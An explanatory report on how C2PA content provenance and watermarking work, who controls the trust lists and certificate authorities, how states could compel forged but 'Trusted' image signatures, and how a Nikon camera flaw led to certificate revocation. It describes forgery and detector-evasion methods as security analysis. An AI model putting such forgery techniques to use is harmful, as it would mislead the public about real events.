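# Who Holds the Signing Keys for AI Content Provenance When States Distrust Each Other

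## How signed provenance works and where trust enters

Content provenance is a record of which device or program made a digital file, when it was made, and what anyone changed afterwards. Interest in it has grown with generative AI, because a convincing photograph of an event that never happened now costs almost nothing to make. The two main techniques are signed provenance and watermarking. Signed provenance attaches a record to the file and protects that record with a digital signature. Watermarking hides a signal in the content's pixels, sound or choice of words. The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

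Both techniques depend on secret numbers, called keys, and on organisations that decide whose keys to trust. Those decisions are mostly administrative among friendly countries, but they become political between states that distrust each other, because a state can give orders to the companies in its territory.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Designers build these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) permits three hash functions, all from the SHA-2 family.

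A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the signing key *sk* secret and publishes the matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which returns "yes" only if the holder of *sk* produced *s* for exactly that message.

A public key does not identify its owner, so it is paired with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to, for example, a certain camera maker. The organisation that signs the certificate is a certificate authority (CA). A second certificate identifies the CA, a third may identify the signer of the second, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the checking software already holds. The roots a program holds make up its trust list. C2PA took this system and its certificate format, X.509, from web security.

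The mathematics stops at the root. No calculation shows that a root certificate deserves its place on the list. Somebody put it there.

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification gives the example of a person taking a picture with a C2PA-enabled camera. (The first such consumer camera was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).) When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes several short statements, called assertions: details of the camera, a thumbnail, and a hash that ties the record to this particular image. It lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with its signing key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, known to the public as a Content Credential, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file. The file also includes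 the camera's certificate and those of any certificate authorities (CAs) between it and the root. The camera normally leaves out the root certificate, because the viewer's software should rely on its own copy.

A camera with an internet connection can make two further requests. It can send a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* documentation compares this to a notary service. The timestamp lets later viewers check whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing, even if it has since expired. The camera can also ask the CA's server whether the certificate has been revoked, meaning declared invalid early, for example because the key was stolen, and then store the server's dated answer in the manifest.

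An offline camera can do neither. Software can add a timestamp later, but only while the certificate is valid. A manifest without a timestamp fails validation once the certificate expires. Expiry is already a problem. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme. The image validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

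Now a newspaper publishes the picture and a reader opens it in a validator, which may be a website, an app or part of a social platform. The validator works through these checks:

1. It hashes the image again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
2. It verifies the signature on the claim, using the public key in the camera's certificate.
3. It looks for a timestamp, checks it against a separate list of timestamp authorities, and confirms that the signing fell within the certificate's lifetime.
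4. It follows the chain of certificates upward until it reaches a root on its trust list, or fails to.
5. It looks for evidence of revocation.

C2PA gives manifests one of three grades. A Well-Formed manifest follows the format. A Valid one also has a matching, in-date signature and no known revocation. A Trusted one also has a certificate chain that ends at a root on a trust list. A forger can issue himself a certificate under any name in minutes, so the Trusted grade, which depends entirely on that list, provides most of the assurance.

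Revocation is the weakest of the checks. If the manifest doesn't include the certificate's revocation status, the validator has to query the CA's server, which can reveal to an observer which file someone is viewing. C2PA therefore makes the online query optional. Golaszewski's team, which did the first formal-methods analysis of the C2PA protocols, considers this a serious error because a thief can keep using a stolen key undetected. The team also found that an attacker can swap one timestamp for another, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, and that two validators that conform to the standard may disagree about the same file. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in the January 2026 version of the specification but addressed none of its concerns in version 2.4, published in April.

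### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the signed bytes have not changed since. The viewer still has to trust the certificate authority (CA) to have matched that key to the right name.

A C2PA signature protects only the bytes it covers. A device can leave parts of a file outside the signature so that, for example, a photographer can remove a location later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS position outside the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed a photograph's GPS position to a false one, and a conforming validator displayed it without a warning.

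A valid signature does not prove that a picture is true. In a white paper answering its critics, C2PA (2025) writes that Content Credentials show only whether provenance data is well formed, untampered and from a listed signer, not whether it is "true". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest crediting a human author can pass all the cryptographic checks even if an AI model made every pixel. C2PA's own threat model includes an attacker who opens a camera and feeds in data between the lens and the processor. The camera then signs the fake as it would a real photo, and no later check will detect it.

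*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. That seems right, and it limits what any provenance scheme can do between hostile states. Viewers who rely on such a scheme to judge a picture have to decide whether to trust the company or institution that signed it, and people in two rival states may decide very differently.

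A missing signature proves even less, because manifests are voluntary and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a file without credentials as unresolved, which is the only safe reading while most authentic photographs have no credentials.

### Watermarks and their detectors

A watermark can survive much of what destroys a manifest because it is part of the content. However, outsiders usually cannot check it, because in most designs the same secret key both embeds and detects the mark. In a common method for text, the key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, the model uses green words more often as it writes, and the detector tests whether the text contains more of them than expected. *PVMark* (2025) explains that the owner cannot publish the key because anyone who had it could remove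 the mark by identifying the green words and replacing them. Knowing the green words would also help a forger write marked text by hand.

The owner runs the detector, and everyone else has to ask the owner to check a file. *DHMark* (2026) describes this as centralised verification, and *Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* (2026) adds that whoever holds the detector's key can also forge the mark. If the detector is public, an attacker can alter a file slightly, query the detector, and repeat until the mark no longer registers. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several marks or separate keys, before any company makes its detector public.

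Researchers are trying to build watermarks that, like signatures, anyone can verify but only the issuer can create. *PVMark* keeps the key secret but has the detector produce a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. *Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* proposes an image mark that anyone with the public key can read offline. The mark would be tied to the image's content, so a copy pasted onto another picture would fail verification. The outlook is poorer for text. The survey in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports a result that robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable marks exist in principle, but are intractable in practice unless the embedding becomes more robust.

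A state that distrusts the issuer can check a foreign signature with software it wrote itself, but to check most foreign watermarks it has to send the file to the watermark owner's detector and trust the result.

### Four powers

People speak of "holding the keys" as if it were one thing. It covers at least four powers, and different bodies usually hold them.

| Power | What the holder decides | Usual holder |
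|---|---|---|
| Signing | Which files go out under a given name | A camera maker, AI company, software firm or publisher |
| Certifying | Which public key belongs to which name | A CA, typically a private company, sometimes a government agency |
| Listing | Which CAs the checking software accepts | The C2PA coalition for Content Credentials; browser and operating-system makers for websites |
| Display | What the viewer sees of the result | The maker of the validator, platform or browser |

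With a typical watermark, one company holds the equivalent of all four.

An entry on a C2PA-style trust list can have start and end dates, so the list's maintainer can stop trusting a CA from a given date without invalidating photographs signed earlier. C2PA also advises validator makers to let users add roots of their choice.

A platform needs no signing key to control what its users see. If it drops the manifest on upload or puts the result three taps away, most users won't see the provenance information, whether or not the signature is valid. Under C2PA, software should not display data from an invalid manifest, and if it does, it must warn the viewer and must not attribute the data to the signer. Young and colleagues would go further by having public tools show only high-confidence results by default and reserving weaker signals for forensic investigators.

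### Compelled issuance

Web security researchers were the first to study the danger from governments carefully. *Certified Lies*, by Soghoian and Stamm, describes the compelled certificate creation attack, in which an agency uses a court order or other legal process to make a certificate authority (CA) issue a false certificate. To comply, the CA only has to skip checking the customer's identity. The agency can also demand an intermediate CA certificate, which lets it make as many false certificates as it likes without the CA's further help or knowledge.

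The attack could work across borders because browsers trusted all CAs equally. When Soghoian and Stamm wrote, Microsoft accepted 264 root CAs, Apple 166 and Firefox 144, and any of them could certify any website. In one of their hypothetical cases, the US National Security Agency compels VeriSign, an American CA, to certify a false site for the Commercial Bank of Dubai, whose real certificate came from Etisalat in the United Arab Emirates. A customer who visited the false site would see the usual lock icon.

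They had no direct evidence that any government had done this. Their indirect evidence came from a trade conference in Washington in October 2009, where an Arizona company, Packet Forensics, was selling small covert interception devices whose marketing pointed to this use. The computer scientist Matt Blaze took the maturity of such products as a sign that the practice was already commonplace. It is reasonable to infer demand from these products, but their sale does not show that any particular CA complied.

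A false certificate bears the signature of the CA that issued it, so anyone who keeps a copy can trace it to that CA. Soghoian and Stamm think this makes governments reluctant to use CAs they run themselves, since discovery would leave proof of their involvement. When a state compels a private CA instead, the signature identifies only the company.

### A forged camera

The same attack could be used with photographs. Suppose state A wants the world to believe that state B's soldiers burned a village. An agency in A generates the picture with an AI model and creates a new key pair. It then orders a CA in A, whose root is on the trust list, to certify the public key as belonging to a camera from a well-known maker. The CA can also certify that the key has strong hardware protection, because under C2PA's rules the CA reviews the evidence and records the security level. The agency signs the picture,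 obtains an accurate timestamp and posts the file.

A validator in B finds that the hash matches, the signature verifies, the timestamp is valid and the certificate chain ends at a listed root. Checking for revocation does not help, because the CA under orders runs the server that answers the query. The validator therefore reports the picture as Trusted.

This attack is in one respect easier than the attack on websites. A false website certificate works only against people whose traffic the attacker can intercept, whereas a falsely signed photograph can spread without any interception. Every copy with its manifest intact names the CA, but that shows only that the CA certified a key. A camera maker outside A could disown the key if it learned of it, but a maker inside A may be under the same orders as the CA.

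To stop the forgery from showing as Trusted, B needs control over which CAs are listed in the software its residents actually use. Signing keys of its own would let B's army and newspapers sign their pictures, and a CA of its own would let B vouch for its own cameras, but the forgery would remain Trusted in both cases. With control of the list, B could remove A's CA or set an end date for it just before the forgery. An end date keeps older photographs trusted only if they carry timestamps, and it works only if the timestamp authorities are reliable. A could order a timestamp authority in its territory to backdate, so B would have to remove that authority as well.

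If B controlled how results are displayed, it would have a milder remedy. It could require platforms to name the CA and its country beside the result, or to withhold the badge from pictures certified in A. If the validators and platforms belong to foreign companies beyond the reach of its law, B can only request such changes. A general-purpose validator also can't drop the CA for B and still follow the C2PA specification, which requires it to include the coalition's roots and allows it to add others. However, C2PA's security guidance allows purpose-built validators that accept only a few chosen roots. B could build one for its courts and ministries, though persuading the public to use it would be harder.

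Distrusting the CA would also discredit new pictures from every honest camera it certified, including cameras that people in A use to photograph what their own government does. B could also use this power against a CA that had certified nothing false, simply because one of its customers had photographed something B's soldiers really did.

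## The C2PA Trust List: an industry coalition decides whose signatures count

A validator that conforms to C2PA's standard must consult C2PA's own trust list, so C2PA controls who is listed as trusted for most Content Credentials. C2PA is legally a unit of a Delaware company, not a public agency or treaty organisation, and technology and media firms govern it through a steering committee.

### Legal home and voting rules

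C2PA drew on two earlier projects, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*: Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which still publishes software and guides for the standard, and Project Origin, a joint effort of the BBC and Microsoft. Its legal form comes from the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a Linux Foundation affiliate that gives standards projects ready-made contracts. Under JDF's membership agreement and charter, C2PA is a "series" of Joint Development Foundation Projects, LLC, a compartment inside the company with its own members and rules. JDF's role is mostly limited to checking that C2PA keeps to its non-profit purpose. Delaware law governs the charter, and members waive the jurisdiction of any court outside the state.

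The C2PA has three levels of membership. Each Steering Member appoints one person to the steering committee. General Members can join the working groups that write the specifications but have no seat on the committee. Contributors work in the groups the committee assigns to them and cannot vote in formal ballots. Steering and General Members must also join the Linux Foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement. The charter reserves no seats for governments or the public.

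The committee tries to decide by consensus. If it fails, a motion needs votes from at least three quarters of the Steering Members that took part in at least two of the last four meetings, with one vote per company. More than a quarter of these members can therefore block a motion. The agreement names six initial members: Adobe, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic from the United States, and Arm and the BBC from Britain. If all six met the attendance requirement, a motion needed five votes, so the four American companies could not pass one alone and the two British members could together block any motion.

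Sony of Japan, the French advertising group Publicis, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI later took seats. In a May 2025 talk, Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design C2PA's admission program, described the coalition as "all of the major tech companies except Apple", according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary he checked. That description is more accurate for American tech companies than for those worldwide.

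Companies elsewhere use the standard, but using it does not give a company a vote on the rules. Leica of Germany and Nikon of Japan have built it into cameras, Samsung of South Korea put it into its Galaxy S25 phones in 2025, and TikTok, then a subsidiary of China's ByteDance, began reading Content Credentials in 2024.

The charter has no nationality test, so a Chinese or Russian company could apply to join, though the steering committee would have to approve it. Members also promise to get any export licence a government requires before sending technical material across a border or to a third party. A US export order could therefore limit what American members share with a foreign member, even if the committee objected.

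### Two approvals before a signature counts

C2PA had published its specification but could not control how companies used it, according to Perry. To address this, it opened the Conformance Program in June 2025. The C2PA steering committee governs the program, and a Conformance Task Force runs it. Under the program, C2PA decides separately which CAs may issue certificates and which products may receive them.

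To join the list, a CA signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence that it meets the Certificate Policy, C2PA's rulebook for issuing certificates. C2PA then lists the CA's root certificate or a subordinate certificate that the CA uses for this purpose.

The maker of a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator takes a longer route, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and SSL.com's guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describe:

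1. The maker files an expression of interest and signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It fills in a template about the product's security: which outside systems the product relies on, how it generates and stores keys, and what protects it against misconfiguration and abuse.
3. Program staff raise questions. If the answers satisfy them, C2PA issues a Conformance Letter and adds the product to a public list.
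4. The maker takes the letter to a listed CA, together with a signing request that contains its public key and the organisation's details. SSL.com also checks the organisation's identity at this stage.
5. The CA issues a certificate with the product's assurance level written into it.

The specification is free to use, and makers don't have to join C2PA. The CAs set their own prices for certificates, as C2PA's *FAQs* explain.

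This is tighter control than anything on the web. A website owner needs to satisfy only a CA, without involving the browser makers, whereas a camera maker needs the coalition's approval before any listed CA may sell it a certificate. A country that got its own CA onto the list still could not certify its camera industry independently, because C2PA would judge each product.

However, the second approval binds CAs by contract, not cryptography. Validators do not check for a Conformance Letter, so a CA under government orders could still certify a camera that C2PA had never examined. If someone later finds out, the rule gives C2PA grounds to act against the CA.

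The certificate identifies the product that made or edited the file, not the person who used it. The core specification leaves out attribution to people and organisations, which C2PA presents as a privacy protection. In Perry's example, C2PA covers the record that a camera took a picture, but not the statement "I, Scott Perry, took the picture". Other groups are writing extensions for such statements. The trust list can therefore help establish which model of phone took a war photograph, but not whether a soldier, a reporter or an intelligence officer was holding the phone.

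### What an assurance level measures

C2PA assigns each product that signs files an assurance level based on how well it protects its keys and the signing process. There are two levels so far. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), another Linux Foundation project, show four, and Perry said that C2PA would add the higher ones later.

The product's design sets the maximum level for its certificates. An individual device can receive a lower-level certificate, because the CA may also ask for live evidence when it issues the certificate, such as proof from the device's hardware that the key sits in a protected chip. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the top level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

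A validator can read the level from the certificate, although most viewers never learn of it. Young and colleagues urge toolmakers to explore ways of showing results from low-security devices so that viewers don't rely on them too heavily. They also note that since version 2.3 of the specification, makers can obtain certificates that reflect how secure a device is when it signs offline. Both changes would help a viewer judge the risk that a thief or hobbyist had extracted a key, but neither would help against a dishonest owner, since a propaganda office can buy a Pixel 10 in a shop and its staged photographs will carry the highest level.

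The grades also depend heavily on what makers report about their own products. About three weeks before the launch, Perry said that companies would assert their own conformance because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to get started, and that the coalition had no way yet to enforce the specification. Independent checks were to come later. Ten months after the launch, Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on self-reported compliance, and that nobody examined a product's source code or behavior. They also found that the program set no security requirements for validators, although the trust list offers no protection if the validator misreads it.

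C2PA writes in its reply to critics that the program "allows for third-party testing". This is compatible with what Golaszewski's team found, because the program can allow testing without requiring it. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares the program to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification schemes, but the comparison is too favorable because those schemes test devices.

The Content Authenticity Initiative lists Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and Sherif Hanna of Google among the three co-chairs of the task force that judges applicants. Google's phone was the first to reach the top level under a program that a Google employee helps to run. There is no evidence of favouritism, and industry bodies often work this way because their members have the expertise. But a government that already suspected the list of serving American companies could easily cite this overlap, and C2PA would have little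 evidence to offer in response because the program relies on self-assessment without an outside auditor.

### The interim list and the timestamp list

Before the program opened, C2PA used what it now calls the Interim Trust List, which it describes as unofficial and internally maintained. A developer could buy a certificate from any CA and ask C2PA to add it to the list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. The simplest and cheapest kind was an ordinary certificate for signing email.

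C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, and since then conforming products have had to use a certificate from a CA on the official list. Certificates on the interim list keep working until they expire. C2PA promises that content signed during a certificate's lifetime "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model", but in practice that holds only for content with a timestamp.

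The changeover left two lists in use at once. Validators may consult the old interim list or ignore it, but if they use both lists, they must show viewers which one a signer came from. The Content Authenticity Initiative noted that C2PA's public Verify website was still using the interim list in early 2026. Two validators could follow the rules and still give different answers about the same photograph, because one might accept the signer as a legacy case while the other doesn't recognise the signer. This is a nuisance between friendly companies, but governments in a dispute could each cite the validator that suited them.

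C2PA's separate list for timestamps contains the CAs that issue certificates to timestamp authorities. The separation is sensible because C2PA can stop trusting a company's timestamps while still trusting its signing certificates, or the reverse. It gives less protection when one company provides both. DigiCert (2025), a large American CA, announced that it was issuing certificates and providing timestamps to makers of C2PA products. A government that wanted a forged photograph with a false date could then serve one order on one company.

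### The first names on the list

The CAs that announced their admission in the program's first months were American. SSL.com, of Houston, Texas, did so on 22 September 2025 in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025). DigiCert followed in November and called itself one of the first CAs on the list. Tauth Labs (2026), a New York company that sells authentication services to communications departments, financial firms and local governments, joined in January.

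The three announcements show where the supply started, but they may not cover the whole list, because companies elsewhere may have joined with less publicity. A listed CA may also not be ready to sell certificates. SSL.com did not announce production certificates until February 2026, nearly five months after its listing. Its announcement, *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), describes the company as the first publicly trusted CA to offer them.

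This early supply of American CAs posed a larger problem for camera makers in countries on bad terms with Washington than for those in Japan or Germany. An American CA has to obey American court orders and sanctions, so such a maker could lose its certificates for reasons unrelated to its cameras. Its government might also ask whether an American agency could order the CA to certify a second key in the maker's name. The maker could guard against losing its certificates by using a listed CA in a country it trusted, but this would not prevent a false certificate in its name, because any listed CA is technically able to issue one.

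### Removal, appeal and sanctions

Under its charter, C2PA can expel a member if three quarters of the eligible Steering Members agree, not counting the company in question. The charter does not require them to give a reason. Expulsion would not by itself remove a CA from the trust list, which is open to any organisation that meets the Certificate Policy. It also would not stop a company's cameras from signing.

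Appeals against the steering committee's decisions go in writing to the chairperson, who considers them "in good faith" with the committee and answers within a reasonable time. The body that made the decision therefore also hears the appeal. Perry said that C2PA's legal agreements with CAs and product makers also provide for mediation and dispute resolution. That may be enough for a commercial dispute, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting it as a fair way to settle whether its national CA had certified a forgery, particularly if the evidence came from a rival's intelligence service.

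The charter has no clause on sanctions, and the closest it comes is the promise about export licences. A clause would make little difference, because an American company has to follow US sanctions law whatever its charter says. If the US Treasury blocked dealings with a foreign CA, C2PA would probably have to end its agreement with that CA, even if the CA had never issued a false certificate. American CAs would also have to turn away a camera maker under the same sanctions. The steering committee's three-quarters rule protects a foreign CA from a hostile minority of members, but not from US sanctions.

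The charter has no provision on government-run CAs, either. C2PA writes that "any organization" that operates a CA and meets the Certificate Policy can be included, which, read literally, covers ministries as well as companies. But this wording doesn't require C2PA to include them, so a ministry that met every technical requirement might still have to argue for inclusion before a committee of foreign companies.

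### Governments as users of the list

Some public bodies now partly depend on this arrangement. On 6 October 2026 the British government's communications service announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content. In *Content Credentials: how we're helping you spot trusted government content*, Government Communications (2026) tells readers they can check who created a picture, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official government channel.

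The announcement doesn't mention C2PA or its trust list. It refers readers to the Content Authenticity Initiative's website for an explanation, and to free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to check a picture. So a British citizen who wants to know whether a British ministry published a picture relies on an American company's software. That company decides which lists the software consults and how it words the result, and it could change either without asking the British government. Golaszewski's team also found that Inspect accepted a signature from a camera whose certificate Nikon had revoked more than six months earlier.

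The promise about official channels goes further than the core standard. A C2PA certificate identifies an approved product, so a reader who wants to confirm that a ministry was behind the picture needs something more, such as an identity extension or a certificate that names the government as the organisation behind the product. Government Communications does not explain which it uses or which CA issued its certificate. This hardly matters for a short trial, but it would in a crisis if a forged ministerial statement appeared with its own credential and the public had to distinguish it from a real one.

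California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large AI providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data and show users what is available, and adds duties for camera and phone makers from 2028. The amendment refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body, but neither it nor the Act names C2PA or its trust list.

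C2PA is the obvious candidate, though its status could be disputed. It calls itself a standards organisation, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues stress that its specification is neither a government nor an international standard. Perry had expected the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt the specification during 2025. Even if the specification qualifies, the law does not tell a platform which CAs to accept, and a manifest can follow the specification and still come from a signer outside the Trust List. Californian law thus creates demand for Content Credentials but leaves the politically awkward choice of CAs to C2PA and the platforms.

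Governments may also be unable to verify signed files for as long as they must keep them. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and Golaszewski's team found C2PA files that had become impossible to verify sooner than that. The team advises policymakers not to rely on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, and wants independent security audits of certified products first.

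### Whether an open policy answers the critics

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by an American non-profit group, objects to how the trust model affects everyone outside it. The review accepts that C2PA does not judge whether content is true, but C2PA's listed authorities still determine which signals count as fully trusted, and a file can look less trustworthy simply because it has no C2PA data. If the public learns to expect a credential, a photographer whose camera maker cannot get a certificate will be at a disadvantage. The review also quotes C2PA's own study of possible harms, which acknowledges that malicious actors, "potentially state actors", might misuse the system. The research for the review ended as the Conformance Program was opening, so the review does not assess the program.

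C2PA replies that its list is open to any CA that meets the published policy. The coalition says it keeps its own list, instead of using the ones that browsers or Adobe's document software rely on, because provenance is a different problem in which it is essential that only trusted entities issue credentials. There is some evidence that the list is open, since Tauth Labs, a small specialist, joined it within eight months of the program's launch, alongside one of the world's largest CAs.

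The reply deals well with the fear that a few big companies will shut out smaller competitors, but less well with distrust between states. The companies on the steering committee control the policy that everyone else must meet, and C2PA approves the products as well as the CAs. More importantly, a policy open to every technically competent CA will sooner or later admit one whose government can order it to certify a forgery. C2PA could avoid this by refusing CAs from countries whose governments it considers likely to give such orders. It would then have to decide which countries those are, and whether they include the United States, where its first CAs are based.

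## Nikon's revoked camera certificates

In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera that anyone could buy to produce a false picture with a genuine signature. Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for that model. The similar forgery described earlier required a certificate authority (CA) under government orders, but this one did not.

### From release to revocation

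On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let the Z6III, a camera that cost about $2,700 in the United States, sign photographs under the C2PA standard. It was the first Nikon product to do so. The company called the feature the Nikon Authenticity Service and aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators. Registered customers could get a certificate through Nikon's Imaging Cloud website and load it onto the camera.

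Within a week, the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign an image it had not taken. His report appeared on 3 September in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III detected* (2025). The flaw was in which images the camera would sign. Horshack had not broken any cryptography, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains. Later that month he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online validator accepted it.

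Golaszewski and colleagues say Nikon revoked the certificates in November 2025, but Nikon's own notices point to September. In the first, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced on 5 September, Nikon announced only the suspension. In the second, an email to registered users that Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces in full, Nikon said that it had confirmed the problem on 4 September and that the certificates already on cameras "will be invalidated".

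Users received that email late in the week before 22 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). By the time that article appeared, Horshack's images were failing validation whenever he forced the software to check for revocation, so the revocation had taken effect. A September revocation also fits the study's summary, which is dated 23 April 2026 and describes a test more than six months after the revocation. The November date given in the study is too late for that.

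Nikon had little choice but to revoke all the certificates. A firmware fix would have stopped new forgeries but left the old ones valid, and nothing in a signature distinguished a false image from a real one. Apple's system can revoke a single picture, but C2PA only lets a certificate authority revoke a certificate. Nikon therefore told its users that no picture signed since the launch could serve as proof of provenance, so even a newspaper that had used the camera honestly for three weeks lost its proof.

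PetaPixel reported that cameras lost their certificates when they connected to Imaging Cloud, but those that stayed offline kept theirs and could go on signing. Anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw only had to keep the camera offline. Nikon warns in its manual that an offline camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid, so a reporter in a town without internet access could take pictures for weeks believing their signatures were good.

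Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still switched off a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### The Maryland study

Most of the team behind the April 2026 study work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one co-author, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance program. Their summary extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

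The team's formal analysis used CPSA, a program that starts from what one party to a protocol has seen and works out every way the rest of the exchange could have gone, including any attacks the protocol allows. The analysis showed that a camera and a validator can both complete their parts correctly and still end up with different timestamps for the same signature. This method finds faults in a protocol's design, so it would not have found Nikon's flaw, because a camera that signs the wrong image still follows the protocol.

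The team judged C2PA against five goals, of which C2PA itself claims only the first two.

| Goal | What a validator should be able to do | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the signed record | Validators may accept revoked certificates, so a thief can sign an altered record |
| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers | The same weakness defeats this goal |
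| Timestamp agreement | Agree with the camera on the time of signing | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validator consistency | Agree with other validators that use the same specification version and trust lists | Conforming validators contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | Detect a change to any part of the file | Devices may leave parts unsigned, such as the location |

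The team concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. The last finding partly reflects a disagreement about the standard's purpose, because C2PA deliberately allows unsigned parts to protect privacy, while the team would use additional signatures instead. The finding on revocation is harder for C2PA to dismiss because it undermines both of C2PA's stated goals.

### A forgery accepted and a real picture rejected

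Golaszewski and colleagues ran Horshack's AI-generated image through two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A viewer who tried both would have had no way to tell which was right.

Some of this disagreement could come from validators using different trust lists, since C2PA's interim list was still optional. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of a fault in the validation rules, but viewers would still see conflicting verdicts.

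Inspect passed an AI-generated picture with a revoked certificate but rejected the unaltered image from the Arizona state government's pilot programme, which had stopped validating after a year. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site also rejected the Arizona image. Losing validation after a year would be a problem for lenders and broadcasters as well as election offices. The team cites American rules that require lenders to keep some records for 25 months and broadcasters to keep records of political advertising for two years.

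Both results follow from how validators get their information, odd as they look together. A certificate contains its own expiry date, so any validator can check it offline. A CA revokes a certificate after issuing it, so the validator needs fresh information from outside the file. C2PA version 2.3 makes the expiry check compulsory, but a validator that finds no usable revocation status in the file may query the CA's server or skip the revocation check. If it skips the check, it records an "informational" code, which does not count as a failure.

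Many developers have chosen to skip the revocation check. In September 2025 the available validation tools did not check for revocation unless the user overrode the default, and Horshack asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to change that default. Validator code that Google (2026) published for version 2.4 still makes no online query. It reads any revocation status saved in the file, and if it finds none that applies, it records that it skipped the check and continues.

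### C2PA's reasons

C2PA gives privacy as a reason for making the online query optional, and this concern is serious between hostile states. If people in state B check pictures from cameras certified in state A, their queries go to a CA in A, and A's intelligence services could learn which pictures interest people in B.

However, this privacy concern applies only to checking a certificate by online query. A CA can also publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked. The validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate itself, so the CA never learns which one it checked. Golaszewski's team prefers this method for its privacy, but C2PA forbids it because the lists can be large and slow to download. That is a reasonable worry for a CA that serves hundreds of millions of phones, but much less so for one camera model that had been signing pictures for three weeks. The privacy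 concern justifies making the online query optional, but not letting validators ignore revocation altogether.

C2PA's other argument rests on the timestamp and the CA's dated statement of the certificate's revocation status, which a camera can save in the file or software can add later. Years afterwards, a validator can use them to confirm that the certificate was valid at signing, without contacting anyone. This works well for expiry, and a file with a valid timestamp should not have the same problem as the Arizona image.

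It works less well against a thief. Suppose someone steals a signing key and the CA revokes the certificate. The thief can still get an accurate timestamp for a new forgery, but he can't get a new answer from the CA that the certificate is good, and the old answer does not cover the later date. Under version 2.3, the lack of a valid answer is not a reason to reject the forgery, so a validator that skips the online query will accept it. C2PA could close this gap without any loss of privacy by requiring validators to reject pictures that have no saved answer covering the time of signing. Pictures from offline cameras would then fail until someone added the missing information, which would be a real problem for war photographers.

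Even that stricter rule would not have caught the Nikon forgeries. Anyone who exploited the flaw before the revocation had a certificate that was valid at the time, so if he saved the CA's answer and a timestamp, both would be accurate. The doubt was whether the camera had taken the pictures, and a timestamp only establishes when someone signed them.

Two validators can also follow the specification and reach opposite results for such a picture. If the file contains a timestamp and a matching "good" answer, a validator may accept the picture at once or first query the CA "for additional assurance". If it queries the CA and the certificate has since been revoked, version 2.3, read literally, requires it to reject the picture unless the timestamp falls within the period that the CA's latest answer covers, usually a few days. This validator catches the forgery but also rejects every honest picture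 signed with the same certificate before the revocation. C2PA says timestamps are there to prevent such rejections.

On balance, C2PA has a good answer on expiry and half an answer on privacy. On revocation the study's criticism stands.

### Misusing a device instead of controlling a CA

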